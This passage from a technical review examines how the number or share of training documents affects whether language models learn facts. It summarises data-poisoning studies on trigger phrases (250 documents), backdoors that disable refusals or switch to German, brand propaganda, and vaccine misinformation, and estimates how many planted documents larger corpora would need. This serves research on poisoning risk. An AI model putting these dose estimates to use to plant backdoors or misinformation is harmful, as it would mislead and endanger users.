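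Models might do worse on questions about obscure things because those questions are harder. Kandpal and colleagues replied that people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, but those people had the background text in front of them, so the comparison is weak. Their retraining experiment is more convincing. They trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a web corpus, then trained another after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had few, most of which the original model had already got wrong. The second model was not a perfectly matched control, because the deletions removed about 30% of the corpus and shortened training by the same proportion. But a general loss of quality would not explain why accuracy fell more on questions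 with more deleted documents.

The figure of 1,000 exposures comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024). They trained models from scratch on invented biographies and calculated, from how accurately each model predicted the details, the minimum number of bits it must have stored. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, models across a wide range of sizes stored about 2 bits per weight, compared with about 1 bit with 100 exposures. These figures describe how many exposures it takes to fill a model with as many facts as it can hold, so a model with room to spare might learn a fact from fewer.

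A model can need many more exposures to learn a fact when its training data also contains a lot of junk text. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without junk. With 300 exposures they stored a third as much, and with 1,000 about three-quarters as much. A fact that a model learns from 100 appearances in a clean experiment may therefore need several hundred in web text.

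Gaber and colleagues tested this in more natural conditions, with invented facts scattered through ordinary web text. In English, accuracy on four-option questions rose from 34% with no exposures to 96%. Accuracy grew roughly logarithmically, climbing quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelling off near 1,000. The documents averaged about 20 tokens, so 300 exposures are about 6,000 tokens, less than one in a million of the 7.2 billion tokens in a standard training run for a model of that size. Each fact had at most 300 documents, so a model given 1,000 exposures read each document at least three times.

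| | What counts as an exposure | Form of the question | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | Document that mentions both entities | Free answer | 25% at about 10 | Over 55% at about 10,000 |
| Gaber and colleagues | Statement of an invented fact | Four options | 34% at 0 | 96% near 1,000 |

Gaber and colleagues suggest that the slower learning in natural text may reflect overcounting of the documents that state a fact, but that can explain only part of the difference. If a third of the counted documents contain the answer, 10,000 documents still supply about 3,300 statements of the fact, more than three times the number at which learning of the invented facts levelled off. The form of the question probably matters too. BLOOM had to write an exact answer, while the smaller models only had to rank four options and got a third of the questions right with no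 exposure to the facts.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that frequency and recall were linked from early in pretraining in every language tested, and that the link grew stronger as training went on. But frequency alone does not determine whether a model knows a particular fact. Gottesman and colleagues tested a model with a billion weights every 20,000 training steps, and called a fact learned if the model went from a wrong answer to a right one between two tests. The model learned 8% of the facts that appeared only 1 to 10 times in the interval, and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times.

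A model can forget only what it once got right, and it gets frequent facts right far more often, so some forgetting of frequent facts is to be expected. If the correct answer is only slightly more probable than a rival, a small change in the probabilities can put the rival ahead, and this counts as forgetting too. The wording of the documents may also matter. Among facts with more than 1,000 appearances, the ones the model answered correctly came more often from passages that named both entities instead of using "he" or "the 47th president". This is only a correlation, but an experimenter could easily test it by replacing such references with names and training the model again.

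#### Differences between architectures

*From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) examines whether some model designs need fewer exposures than others to learn a fact. The researchers trained four designs, each in two sizes, on the same 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and counted the sentences that mentioned both halves of each fact. The LLaMA design did best overall. Among the larger models, LLaMA got 32.7% right on facts with fewer than 1,024 mentions, compared with 28.6% for GPT-2. GPT-2 did better on facts with more mentions, getting 87.5% right compared with 85.4% for LLaMA.

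They summarised each model's efficiency with a formula in which x is the number of mentions and a higher α means faster learning:

probability of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α

For the smaller models, α was 0.103 for LLaMA and 0.084 for GPT-2. By this formula, GPT-2 would need about 290 mentions to match LLaMA's accuracy at 100. The formula fits common facts badly. It predicts 57% accuracy for the smaller LLaMA model at 1,000 mentions and 73% at 100,000, but the model scored 88.7% on facts with at least 1,024 mentions.

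Allen-Zhu and Li found the opposite ranking. At 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored 1.3 times as much as LLaMA. Their GPT-2 was a modernised version with a different way of encoding word positions, which may explain the conflict. Differences of a few points between single models can also come from the training seed, so neither ranking seems reliable.

The evidence on model size also conflicts. Gottesman and colleagues found that larger models did better on facts with at least 100 mentions but hardly any better on rarer ones. Christoph and colleagues found that larger models did better on the rarer facts but not clearly better on the common ones. One likely reason is that Gottesman and colleagues had the models write their own answers, which a model gets right only when the correct answer is the most probable continuation. Christoph and colleagues had the models rank a fixed list, so a small rise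 in the probability of a rare fact could change the score.

### What one encounter does

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* tracked individual facts step by step during training. The researchers continued pretraining partly trained OLMo models and inserted 120 invented passages, such as an account of the fortieth government of Mars. They inserted 40 passages once, another 40 ten times word for word, and the last 40 ten times in different paraphrases. Repeated insertions were 100 training steps apart, and each step used about 4 million tokens.

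After an update that includes the passage, the log probability of the right answer rises for several steps, because the training procedure blends each gradient with recent ones. The gain from one encounter is the height of that peak:

gain = log p(answer) at the peak − log p(answer) before the update

The gain from each encounter with the passage was largest for sentences copied from it, smaller for paraphrases of them, and smallest for questions that required combining several sentences. The gain was larger in a model with 7 billion weights than in one with 1 billion, but it was no larger after 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 170 billion.

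The gain then fades, quickly at first and more slowly later. If R(t) is the share of the total gain that remains t steps after the last peak, then:

R(t₂) ≈ R(t₁) − a × log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

For exact copies in the middle of pretraining, *a* was 0.25, so the model lost a quarter of its original gain with every tenfold increase in elapsed time. It lost half of that gain between steps 10 and 1,000, but only another 7.5% between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

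Extending the line to zero suggests that the gain would disappear about 105 billion tokens after the last exposure. The researchers therefore propose a learnability threshold: if a fact appears at longer intervals than this, the model loses each gain before it sees the fact again and never learns it. At that threshold, a fact would have to appear roughly 60 times, evenly spaced, in Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining to be learned. This is a hypothesis, and the 105 billion figure is extrapolated from only about 6 billion tokens of training after the insertions. The threshold also depends on the training set-up. With batches one-sixteenth the size, the gains were larger but were projected to disappear after only 3 billion tokens. Small fine-tuning experiments use small batches, so their effects may be both stronger and shorter-lived than those in a developer's training run.

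This account also explains why a model can seem to learn a fact suddenly, since small gains in an answer's log-probability can leave the printed answer unchanged. For example, an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 needs a gain of 6.2 nats to reach 1 in 2.

#### Spacing and paraphrase

The OLMo experiment always left 100 steps between insertions, so it did not test whether spacing helps. The effect can be estimated from the decay formula, assuming that every encounter adds the same gain and that the gains fade independently. With a = 0.25, a gain disappears completely after 10,000 steps. In a run of that length, ten encounters at the start would leave nothing at the end. Ten spaced 1,000 steps apart, with the last one 1,000 steps before the end, would leave 0.86 of one encounter's gain. Ten that all came 1,000 steps before the end would leave 2.5 times one encounter's gain. Spaced encounters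 therefore leave more than an early burst but less than a late one. Someone who publishes web pages cannot choose when a developer's training run will use them, so steady repetition is the safer option.

Exact copies produced larger gains than paraphrases at first, even on reworded questions, but those gains faded faster. After 2,000 steps, the model was at about the same level whether it had seen ten copies or ten paraphrases. The advantage of paraphrasing was that the model did almost as well on reworded questions as on the original sentences, while a gap remained with copies.

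Facts learned from paraphrases faded more slowly in seven of nine comparisons across stages of pretraining and types of question, equally fast in one and faster in one, which is less consistent than the researchers' summary implies. The main benefit of paraphrases may be that they help the model use the fact in new contexts. Gaber and colleagues cite earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which about five varied versions of a text were enough for this.

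### Effects after very few presentations

Some changes need far less repetition than learning a fact does. For example, 250 documents can teach a model to react to a trigger phrase, as the next section describes. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* reports an effect after only three presentations of one text.

The odd text about vermilion mentioned earlier was one of 1,320 in this experiment, each built around one of 12 keywords, such as "haggis" or "electrician". The investigators trained a model on one text at a time and measured how much more likely the keyword became after unrelated prompts on the same theme:

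priming score = average over the prompts of p(keyword after training) / p(keyword before training)

The best predictor of the score was how surprising the keyword had been in its own text. Keywords that the untrained model gave a probability below about 1 in 1,000 spread to other contexts, while more probable ones spread little. The pattern held in three model families. It was already clear after three presentations, spaced 20 training steps apart.

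The researchers then made the keyword less surprising by adding intermediate sentences to the 48 texts that had spread most. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original text. This is good evidence that surprise itself causes part of the spread.

Three presentations are not enough to teach a model a fact in a developer's pretraining run, though. The text made up an eighth of each batch that included it, while each passage in the OLMo experiment shared its batch with about 2,000 other sequences. The score is also a ratio, so a word that goes from one chance in a million to one in 10,000 scores 100, even though almost no user would ever see it. Some of the changes were visible, but they involved a word spreading to the wrong places, which is different from a model coming to treat a claim as true.

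### When documents disagree

For most facts that matter to a country or a company, the training data also contains contradictory claims, so the number of times a fact appears only partly determines whether a model learns it. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examined training data in which contradictory answers appeared equally often and in the same format. When the false answers were random errors, a model with 86 million weights showed a correctness preference of 59.0%. Models with 26 million weights or fewer did no better than chance on the main corpus.

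A plausible reason is that true answers follow a pattern that a model can learn, while random errors have to be memorised one at a time. The investigators were motivated by a related idea but could not confirm it as the cause. One of their tests does show that the pattern of the errors matters. In models with 418 million to 3 billion weights, the measure fell from 5 points above the no-preference level to 7 points below it when the false answers followed a rule that the model could learn. The correct answer still outweighed the particular false one that appeared in training. Consistent misinformation may therefore be harder for a model to filter out than scattered mistakes.

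The apparent source of a claim may also matter. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, argue that models may learn during training to give more weight to reliable sources. Allen-Zhu and Li offer some indirect support. When they put a special marker at the start of every useful text, like a website's name at the top of its pages, the twentyfold loss caused by junk shrank to twofold, even though they did not tell the model which marker to attend to. But the useful text was simply full of facts worth storing, and the junk did not make competing claims, so the result does not show that a model would adopt a trusted site's claims over a dubious site's. The experiments with synthetic documents, described later, test source credibility more directly.

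Tests that put the conflicting texts in the prompt are easier to run. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models contradictory statements from invented sources. The models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's statement could reverse this preference. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that none of the models it tested consistently chose the trustworthy source when two disagreed. Llama models strongly favoured whichever source came first, and GPT-4o often favoured the last. These models are now old, and reading two texts side by side is different from training on them months apart. Still, the effect of repetition suggests that a credible source may not outweigh a less credible one that appears more often.

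Claims that a model has seen many times in training are harder to override. Gottesman and colleagues gave their model prompts containing false statements, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then asked it for the fact in question. After 10,000 training steps, it repeated the false answer in 58% to 78% of cases. After about one pass through Wikipedia, it did so much less often, but mainly for facts whose true answer often appeared alongside the subject. Rare facts remained the easiest to override. If the same holds for training documents, a small number of them should have the most effect on subjects about which little has been written.

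#### Mentions that make no claim

A document can influence some answers just by mentioning a name. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. In the corpus they counted, France appears 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, although Brazil has about 15 times the area. A model that always picked the country mentioned more often would get this pair wrong, but it would often be right about other pairs because larger countries tend to be mentioned more (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales).

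Researchers trained models with 163 million weights on 1.1 billion tokens and used a regression at each checkpoint to find what best predicted the models' answers to questions comparing two countries. At first, the models picked the country mentioned more often in the training data. Later, they picked whichever country came first or last in the question. They went on to pick the correct country only if at least 0.1% of the training data consisted of correctly solved comparisons. With 0.01% or none, they kept choosing by position.

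To check that mention counts caused the early behaviour, Chan and colleagues changed the training text so that all countries appeared about equally often. The frequency phase became much weaker, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion weights, trained only on natural text, went through the same three phases in the same order, though some phases were missing for some tasks and model sizes.

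The small models' synthetic examples used the same wording as the test, so memorisation may partly explain their final phase. It can't explain the early preference for familiar names, which was just as strong without any such examples. The small models also never lost this preference completely. Late in training, they were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequently mentioned country.

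The effect of extra mentions should depend heavily on how many there are already. Chan and colleagues' regression uses the logarithm of the ratio between two counts. Luxembourg has 6.8 million mentions in the corpus, so 10,000 more would raise its count by 0.15% and should make no visible difference. For a company with 100 mentions, the same 10,000 would multiply the count by about 100. The model could then rank the company above better-known rivals in any comparison where it still relies on familiarity.

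## Number of documents or share of the corpus: triggers, brands and medical claims

How much documents change a model's answers could depend on their number or on their share of the training text. Suppose 1,000 documents make up 0.01% of a small model's training text and visibly change its answers. For the same effect, a model trained on 100 times as much text would need 1,000 documents if the number matters, but 100,000 if the share matters. Most of the relevant experiments come from security research on data poisoning, in which someone deliberately adds documents to a training set to change how a model behaves.

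Early work measured the dose of planted text as a share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were text promoting a chosen behaviour. In one set of models, this text took one side in 50 product comparisons, such as HP versus Epson printers, and the wrong side in 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. After post-training, the researchers compared the probabilities of answers for and against the promoted side on questions held out of training. The models leaned towards the promoted side on both kinds of comparison.

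Here, 0.1% of the corpus was 100 million tokens. The 100 comparisons apparently split these, so each got about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues tried lower shares only for a simpler behaviour, in which a trigger phrase makes the model produce nonsense. The effect was clear from 0.001% (a million tokens) upwards but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so changing the share also changed the count, and the results cannot separate their effects.

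### 250 documents at every model size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the corpus. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, so the runs ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each run included 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a rare phrase to nonsense, scattered at random through the training data. They trained each combination with three seeds, for a total of 72 models.

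To measure the effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the phrase at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is high for text that is hard to predict. When it rose by more than 50, the text was visibly degraded.

The phrase did not have this effect with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training run for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A twentyfold dilution made no visible difference. The threshold here, between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens, also fits the earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where it was between 100,000 and a million.

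The larger models read more text but may also learn more from each document. If these two effects cancelled out, the required number of documents would look constant even though dilution mattered. The runs with half and double the usual text are evidence against this, because they changed the dilution fourfold without changing the model, and the results hardly changed.

Souly and colleagues also tested dilution in a model of fixed size. They resumed the training of Pythia 6.9B with samples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. These samples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, and the success rate depended on how many the model was trained on, almost regardless of their share. However, the model needed more samples when many of them fell in the same batch. The researchers suspect that it needs a certain number of separate updates that include the new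 behaviour. When a few hundred documents are scattered through a large corpus, nearly all of them fall in different updates, so the number of documents is almost the same as the number of updates that include them.

#### The same test in finetuning

The results for finetuning were similar. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to stop refusing requests after a trigger, and increased the ordinary training data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The success rate again depended on the number of trigger examples. They repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and also trained it to switch to German. The switch worked more than 80% of the time once the training data included between 50 and 90 trigger examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The share required therefore fell from 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset to less than 0.1% of the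 largest.

The learning rate mattered more than the hundredfold change in dataset size. When the researchers lowered the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1, the number of trigger examples required rose from 20 to 90. The number required depends on the training recipe as well as the behaviour, so no count, including 250, is a constant of language models.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found a clearer role for dilution. In its main finetuning set-up, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 trigger examples to learn to answer in German after the trigger. When the data also included 100,000 ordinary examples, the model learned the behaviour with 500 trigger examples but not with 400. Adding more ordinary data to 500 trigger examples also weakened the effect once the average batch contained fewer than one of them. With batches of 128, that happens when the dataset exceeds 64,000 examples. But training only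 on trigger examples could fail too. A small Gemma model trained on 15,000 of them did not show the behaviour. More examples helped, but longer training did not.

The dependence on batches cannot be universal, because GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German with batches of a single example. In the largest dataset, this meant that fewer than one update in a thousand included the trigger. Still, the two sets of results show that a fixed count can be a good approximation over a wide range and then fail outside it. Olmo 3's pretraining is about 23 times as long as the longest run that Souly and colleagues tried.

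#### Fading under further training

A trigger that works at the end of an experiment may not work in a finished product. Souly and colleagues tested this on the switch to German, but not on their 72 models. As they continued pretraining Pythia on ordinary text, the success rate fell slowly. In one test it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, the same pattern as the fading of facts described earlier. How quickly it fell depended on how the trigger samples had been spread out, even among models that all started near 100%.

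When all the trigger examples came at the start of training, finetuning on 100,000 ordinary examples afterwards brought the trigger's success rate close to zero, however many trigger examples the model had read.

More complicated behaviours may also take more poisoned data to instil, a question Souly and colleagues left open. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the earlier pretraining experiments tested only chatbots' text, not AI agents' actions.

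### Rare phrases and familiar topics

The result for triggers attracted attention because one person could write 250 documents. It does not show that 250 documents can change what a model says about a country or a well-known company. The corpus may contain millions of other documents about a familiar subject, but it has no other text about a rare phrase.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a language model reproduces the frequencies in its training text. If n documents make a new claim and m documents make the opposite claim, then:

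probability of the new claim = n/(n + m)

For a rare phrase, m is zero. Once the model has been trained on enough documents to learn the pattern, the probability is close to 1, however much unrelated text the corpus contains.

Now suppose that 10,000 documents compare two printer makers, half in favour of each. Adding 250 documents for one maker raises its share from 50% to 51.2%. In a corpus ten times as large, with ten times as many comparisons, the same 250 documents would raise it only to 50.1%, and reaching 51.2% would take 2,500. In this model, the size of the shift depends on the ratio of new documents to existing ones on the same question. If the existing documents on that question grow in proportion to the corpus, the number of new documents needed for a given shift is a fixed share of the corpus.

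Real models sometimes copy the frequencies in their training data. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* reports mathematics experiments that paired each correct solution with one wrong solution. In one condition, all the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule, and models with 3.5 million to 86 million weights gave the correct solution 43.5% to 48.8% of the probability. Much of the shortfall from 50% arose because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. When the lengths matched, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%, close to the 50% that copying the frequencies would produce. These models are tiny, and the test supports the formula only for equal frequencies.

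A more general argument for share comes from Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They consider a model whose weights minimise the average loss on its training text, and then replace a small share ε of that text. If the loss is smooth, then:

change in weights ≈ −ε × H⁻¹ × g

Here g is the difference between the gradients of the new text and the old text. H is the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss on the old text rises when the weights move away from their best values. For a given H and g, the change is proportional to the new text's share of the corpus, and the number of documents affects the change only by changing that share.

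The formula requires the curvature to be positive in every direction, and a rare phrase plausibly violates this condition. If the existing text never includes the phrase, that text puts almost no constraint on weights that affect only what the model writes after the phrase. The curvature in those directions is close to zero, so even a tiny ε could produce a large change. For a familiar topic, existing documents constrain the weights, and the constraint is stronger when those documents make up a larger share of the corpus. Halder and colleagues did not study triggers or topics, so this extends their argument, but it leads to the same ratio of new text to existing text as the simple model.

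Their own measurements concern a different outcome, the loss of general quality when part of the corpus is corrupted. They compared corrupted models with clean ones of the same size trained on the same amount of text. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text followed a power law, Cεᵃ, where ε is the corrupted share. A smooth loss would give an exponent of 2, so doubling a small share would quadruple the damage. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. Share is a sensible unit for this kind of damage, but the theory that assumes a smooth loss leaves out something about how real models learn.

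#### Evidence that share can matter for facts

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives experimental evidence that share of the corpus matters. The researchers mixed invented biographies with web text and asked models to recall details such as a person's birthplace or employer. A model with 70 million weights, trained on 320,000 biographies, recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up between 10% and 25% of the text. Its accuracy rose steadily only when the share exceeded 30%. A model with 410 million weights, trained on 1.28 million biographies, stayed near zero accuracy up to a 30% share, then reached 80% accuracy at 40%.

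Longer training did not compensate for a low share. With the biographies at 20% of the text, the researchers extended training to 512 billion tokens. Each biography then appeared about 3,000 times in the smaller model's training and about 200 times in the larger model's, but accuracy remained near zero. The invented facts that Gaber and colleagues scattered through web text needed only a few hundred exposures to be learned.

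Gu and colleagues attribute this to a model's limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever reduces total loss most. If a set of biographies is a small part of the text, using that capacity to predict web pages may reduce the loss more than using it to predict the biographies, no matter how many times the model is trained on them. Larger models have more capacity, so their critical share is lower.

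This is good evidence that a high count does not guarantee learning, but it is weaker evidence about a single topic, because a preference between two companies takes up far less of a model's capacity than hundreds of thousands of biographies. One remedy the researchers tested was to drop some of the biographies at random so that the rest appeared more often. The model then memorised more people in total, which supports this reading.

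The rest of the training text may also affect what a model learns. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained models on conflicting claims and found that the models learned faster from formal text with few spelling errors. They concluded that models give more weight to text with features that suggest it agrees with most of the data. If so, a few documents that contradict a large body of text could have even less influence than their number suggests.

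A test by Souly and colleagues gives direct evidence that competing text can cancel a trigger. The researchers first used 90 or 180 examples to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German when it saw a trigger. They then trained it on German questions with English answers, the opposite behaviour. About 100 of these examples reduced the trigger's success rate to below 30%. The competing examples probably had more effect because they came last, but the test compared similar numbers of examples, which is very different from comparing 250 documents with 100,000.

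#### Reasons why a small count might still work

Even when millions of documents are about a company, few of them may answer a given question. A car maker may appear in many reviews and news stories, of which only a few compare its roadside assistance with a particular rival's. On such narrow questions, m in the formula could be small even for a famous name.

Existing documents don't always fix a model's attitude firmly, either. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 100 examples in instruction tuning, a form of post-training, gave arbitrary words and phrases a negative slant. This is closer to changing what a model says about a topic than making it produce nonsense is, but the examples came late in training, when they have the most effect.

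Experiments on false facts also show effects from a modest number of documents. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts and found a belief rate of 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. These documents were the only training data, so the experiment did not test whether mixing them with other data would weaken the effect. The plausibility of the claim also matters, as the next section describes.

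### One-sided text about pairs of companies

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested doses on three pairs of real companies: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short texts that favoured the first company on grounds such as safety, comfort or cost. They used 40 in training and kept 20 for the test.

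The researchers pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text, with one-sided text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then post-trained the models on data that contained none of it. The score is the share of held-out texts for which the model gave a higher likelihood to the version favouring the promoted company than to the same text with the names swapped. Models trained without the one-sided text scored between 51% and 57%, so they had little preference for either version.

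The table gives the change from the clean model of the same size, in percentage points, averaged over the three pairs.

| Model size | Before post-training: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | After post-training: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
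| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

At the highest dose, the effect before post-training was almost the same at every model size, between 18.6 and 20.7 points. But the doses are shares of the corpus, and the corpus grew with the model, so larger models saw more one-sided text at the same dose. The result therefore doesn't show that larger models need no more one-sided text than smaller ones, as the 250-document finding might suggest.

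#### Converting shares into tokens

Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per weight, which comes to about 2.6 billion tokens for the smallest model (65 million weights) and 52 billion for the largest (1.3 billion weights).

| Share | Smallest model (65 million) | Largest model (1.3 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 26,000 tokens | 520,000 tokens |
| 0.01% | 260,000 tokens | 5.2 million tokens |
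| 0.1% | 2.6 million tokens | 52 million tokens |

At any fixed share, the largest model was trained on 20 times as much one-sided text as the smallest. If the effect is steady across model sizes at a fixed share, it could be because the effect depends on share, or because all the models had reached a ceiling. A steady effect therefore does not show that a fixed number of documents is enough.

The lower doses help to separate these explanations. At 0.001%, the effect was not steady but rose from 3.0 points to 11.2 as the number of tokens grew from 26,000 to 520,000. If share alone decided the outcome, it should have stayed about the same. The results also include four pairs of models that read similar amounts of one-sided text at shares that differ by a factor of ten:

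| One-sided tokens | Smaller model, higher share | Larger model, lower share |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000 and 284,000 | 65 million, 0.01%: +9.5 | 709 million, 0.001%: +11.1 |
| 600,000 and 520,000 | 150 million, 0.01%: +16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001%: +11.2 |
| 2.6 and 2.8 million | 65 million, 0.1%: +18.6 | 709 million, 0.01%: +17.6 |
| 6.0 and 5.2 million | 150 million, 0.1%: +20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01%: +18.7 |

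The effect averaged 16.1 points at the higher share and 14.7 at the lower one, so a tenfold dilution reduced it only slightly. Token count predicts these results much better than share does. The effect grows with token count up to a few million tokens, then levels off near 20 points.

This is some support for counting documents even when the text concerns real companies. It is weaker than the evidence for triggers, because in each pair the model trained on the more diluted documents was also about nine or eleven times as large, and a larger model may learn more from the same text. Varying the amount of ordinary text for a model of fixed size would rule this out, but Graf and colleagues did not do that.

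The companies were also an easy case. The clean models scored close to 50%, so the new text had no strong preference to overcome, and the held-out questions closely resembled the training texts. Without a strong existing preference, the choice between Citroen and Renault may be more like a rare phrase than a subject on which most of the corpus supports one view. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* did include some well-established facts, such as the height of Everest, but tested them at only one share of the corpus.

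The effect may have levelled off because the same 40 texts were repeated. Texts of this kind averaged about 37 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so 26,000 tokens would be about 520 copies, or 13 of each text. At the highest dose, the largest model would have trained on each text about 26,000 times. Extra copies at that level probably add almost nothing, and more varied text might have raised the effect further.

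Graf and colleagues report no repeat runs or error bars. Three pairs of companies with 20 held-out texts each give 60 comparisons. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a score based on 60 independent yes-or-no verdicts must differ from 50% by about 18 points to be reliably detected. The scores of 71% to 74% at the highest dose exceed that threshold. The smallest effects do not, so the evidence for them is the regular pattern across sizes and doses rather than any one score.

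#### What remained after post-training

At the 0.1% dose, post-training left 40% of the effect in the smallest model (7.4 of 18.6 points). The fraction was 28% at 150 million weights, 25% at 260 million, and 4% and 14% in the two largest models. At the lower doses, the fraction started higher but also declined with model size. At 0.001%, for example, the smallest model kept 60% of its effect and the largest about 20%.

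In the largest model, the dose no longer made a visible difference after post-training. The effects at the three doses were 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points, although the highest dose was 100 times the lowest. With 60 comparisons and one run at each dose, none of these effects is clearly distinguishable from zero.

Banaei and colleagues found a much higher figure, 89%, but they measured the probability of the original documents, not preferences on held-out texts. Graf and colleagues also switched the test from the style of the training text to the assistant's conversation format, so part of the loss could come from poor transfer between formats instead of removal by post-training.

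Results for plainer text fit that explanation. One-sided text without labels marking it as a conversation moved the largest model by 18.2 points before post-training, about as much as the conversational version did. After post-training, the effect was −0.3 points for the plain version and 2.6 points for the conversational one, but the difference between the two is too small to be sure of. Most web documents are closer to the plain version, so an ordinary article's opinion may not carry through to a model's answers.

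Larger models may not always lose more. Zhang and colleagues still found product and factual preferences after two stages of post-training in models with up to 7 billion weights, though their post-training used different data and their models were trained on up to 100 million tokens of one-sided text. Neither experiment tested models with more than 7 billion weights, so the decline between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights is a poor guide to what happens in today's largest models.

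### Medical claims

Vaccines are a better test of a contested subject, because any large corpus contains a lot of accurate text about them. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues replaced part of a training corpus with medical misinformation. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that 2,000 articles about vaccines, or one million tokens out of 100 billion (0.001%), increased harmful content by 4.8%. According to TechSpot, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information at that share, and the harm extended to medical subjects that the articles had not covered.

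The 4.8% could be a rise in percentage points or a relative increase. If it means percentage points, about one extra answer in 20 was harmful. If it is a relative increase, to a rate of about 7%, the rate rose by only a third of a percentage point. Either change would matter in a system that many patients consult, but most of the tests described earlier would not detect the smaller one. NYU Langone, the hospital system where some of the researchers work, reports that popular medical benchmarks did not detect the difference between altered and unaltered models.

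The million tokens come to about 500 per article and are more than twice the text in the 250 documents that produced a trigger. The experiment suggests that about this much text can have some effect even against a large body of opposing text. It does not show that the same amount would be enough for a larger corpus.

Alber and colleagues assumed that it would not. TechSpot quotes their estimate that a similar effect on the largest Llama 2 model, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would require 40,000 articles. They reached this figure by keeping the share fixed:

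2 trillion × 0.001% = 20 million tokens

20 million ÷ 500 tokens per article = 40,000 articles

If the count were constant, as it was for triggers, 2,000 articles would be enough. The two rules differ by a factor of 20 here. For Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, a constant share would require 118,000 articles, while a constant count would still require 2,000. The amount of accurate text about vaccines presumably grows with the corpus, which supports the higher figure. The company experiment supports the lower one because dilution had little effect, though the larger models may have compensated for it. To settle the question, researchers would need to run the trigger experiment on a subject like vaccines, using the same model and articles each time and changing only the amount of ordinary text.

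## Teaching false facts with 500 to 40,000 synthetic documents

The models in the company experiment had almost no preference among the brands it used. Changing an answer that most of the training corpus supports, such as the usual oven temperature for a cake, should take more text. The most closely studied way to change such an answer is synthetic document finetuning, which trains a finished model on documents written to support a false claim.

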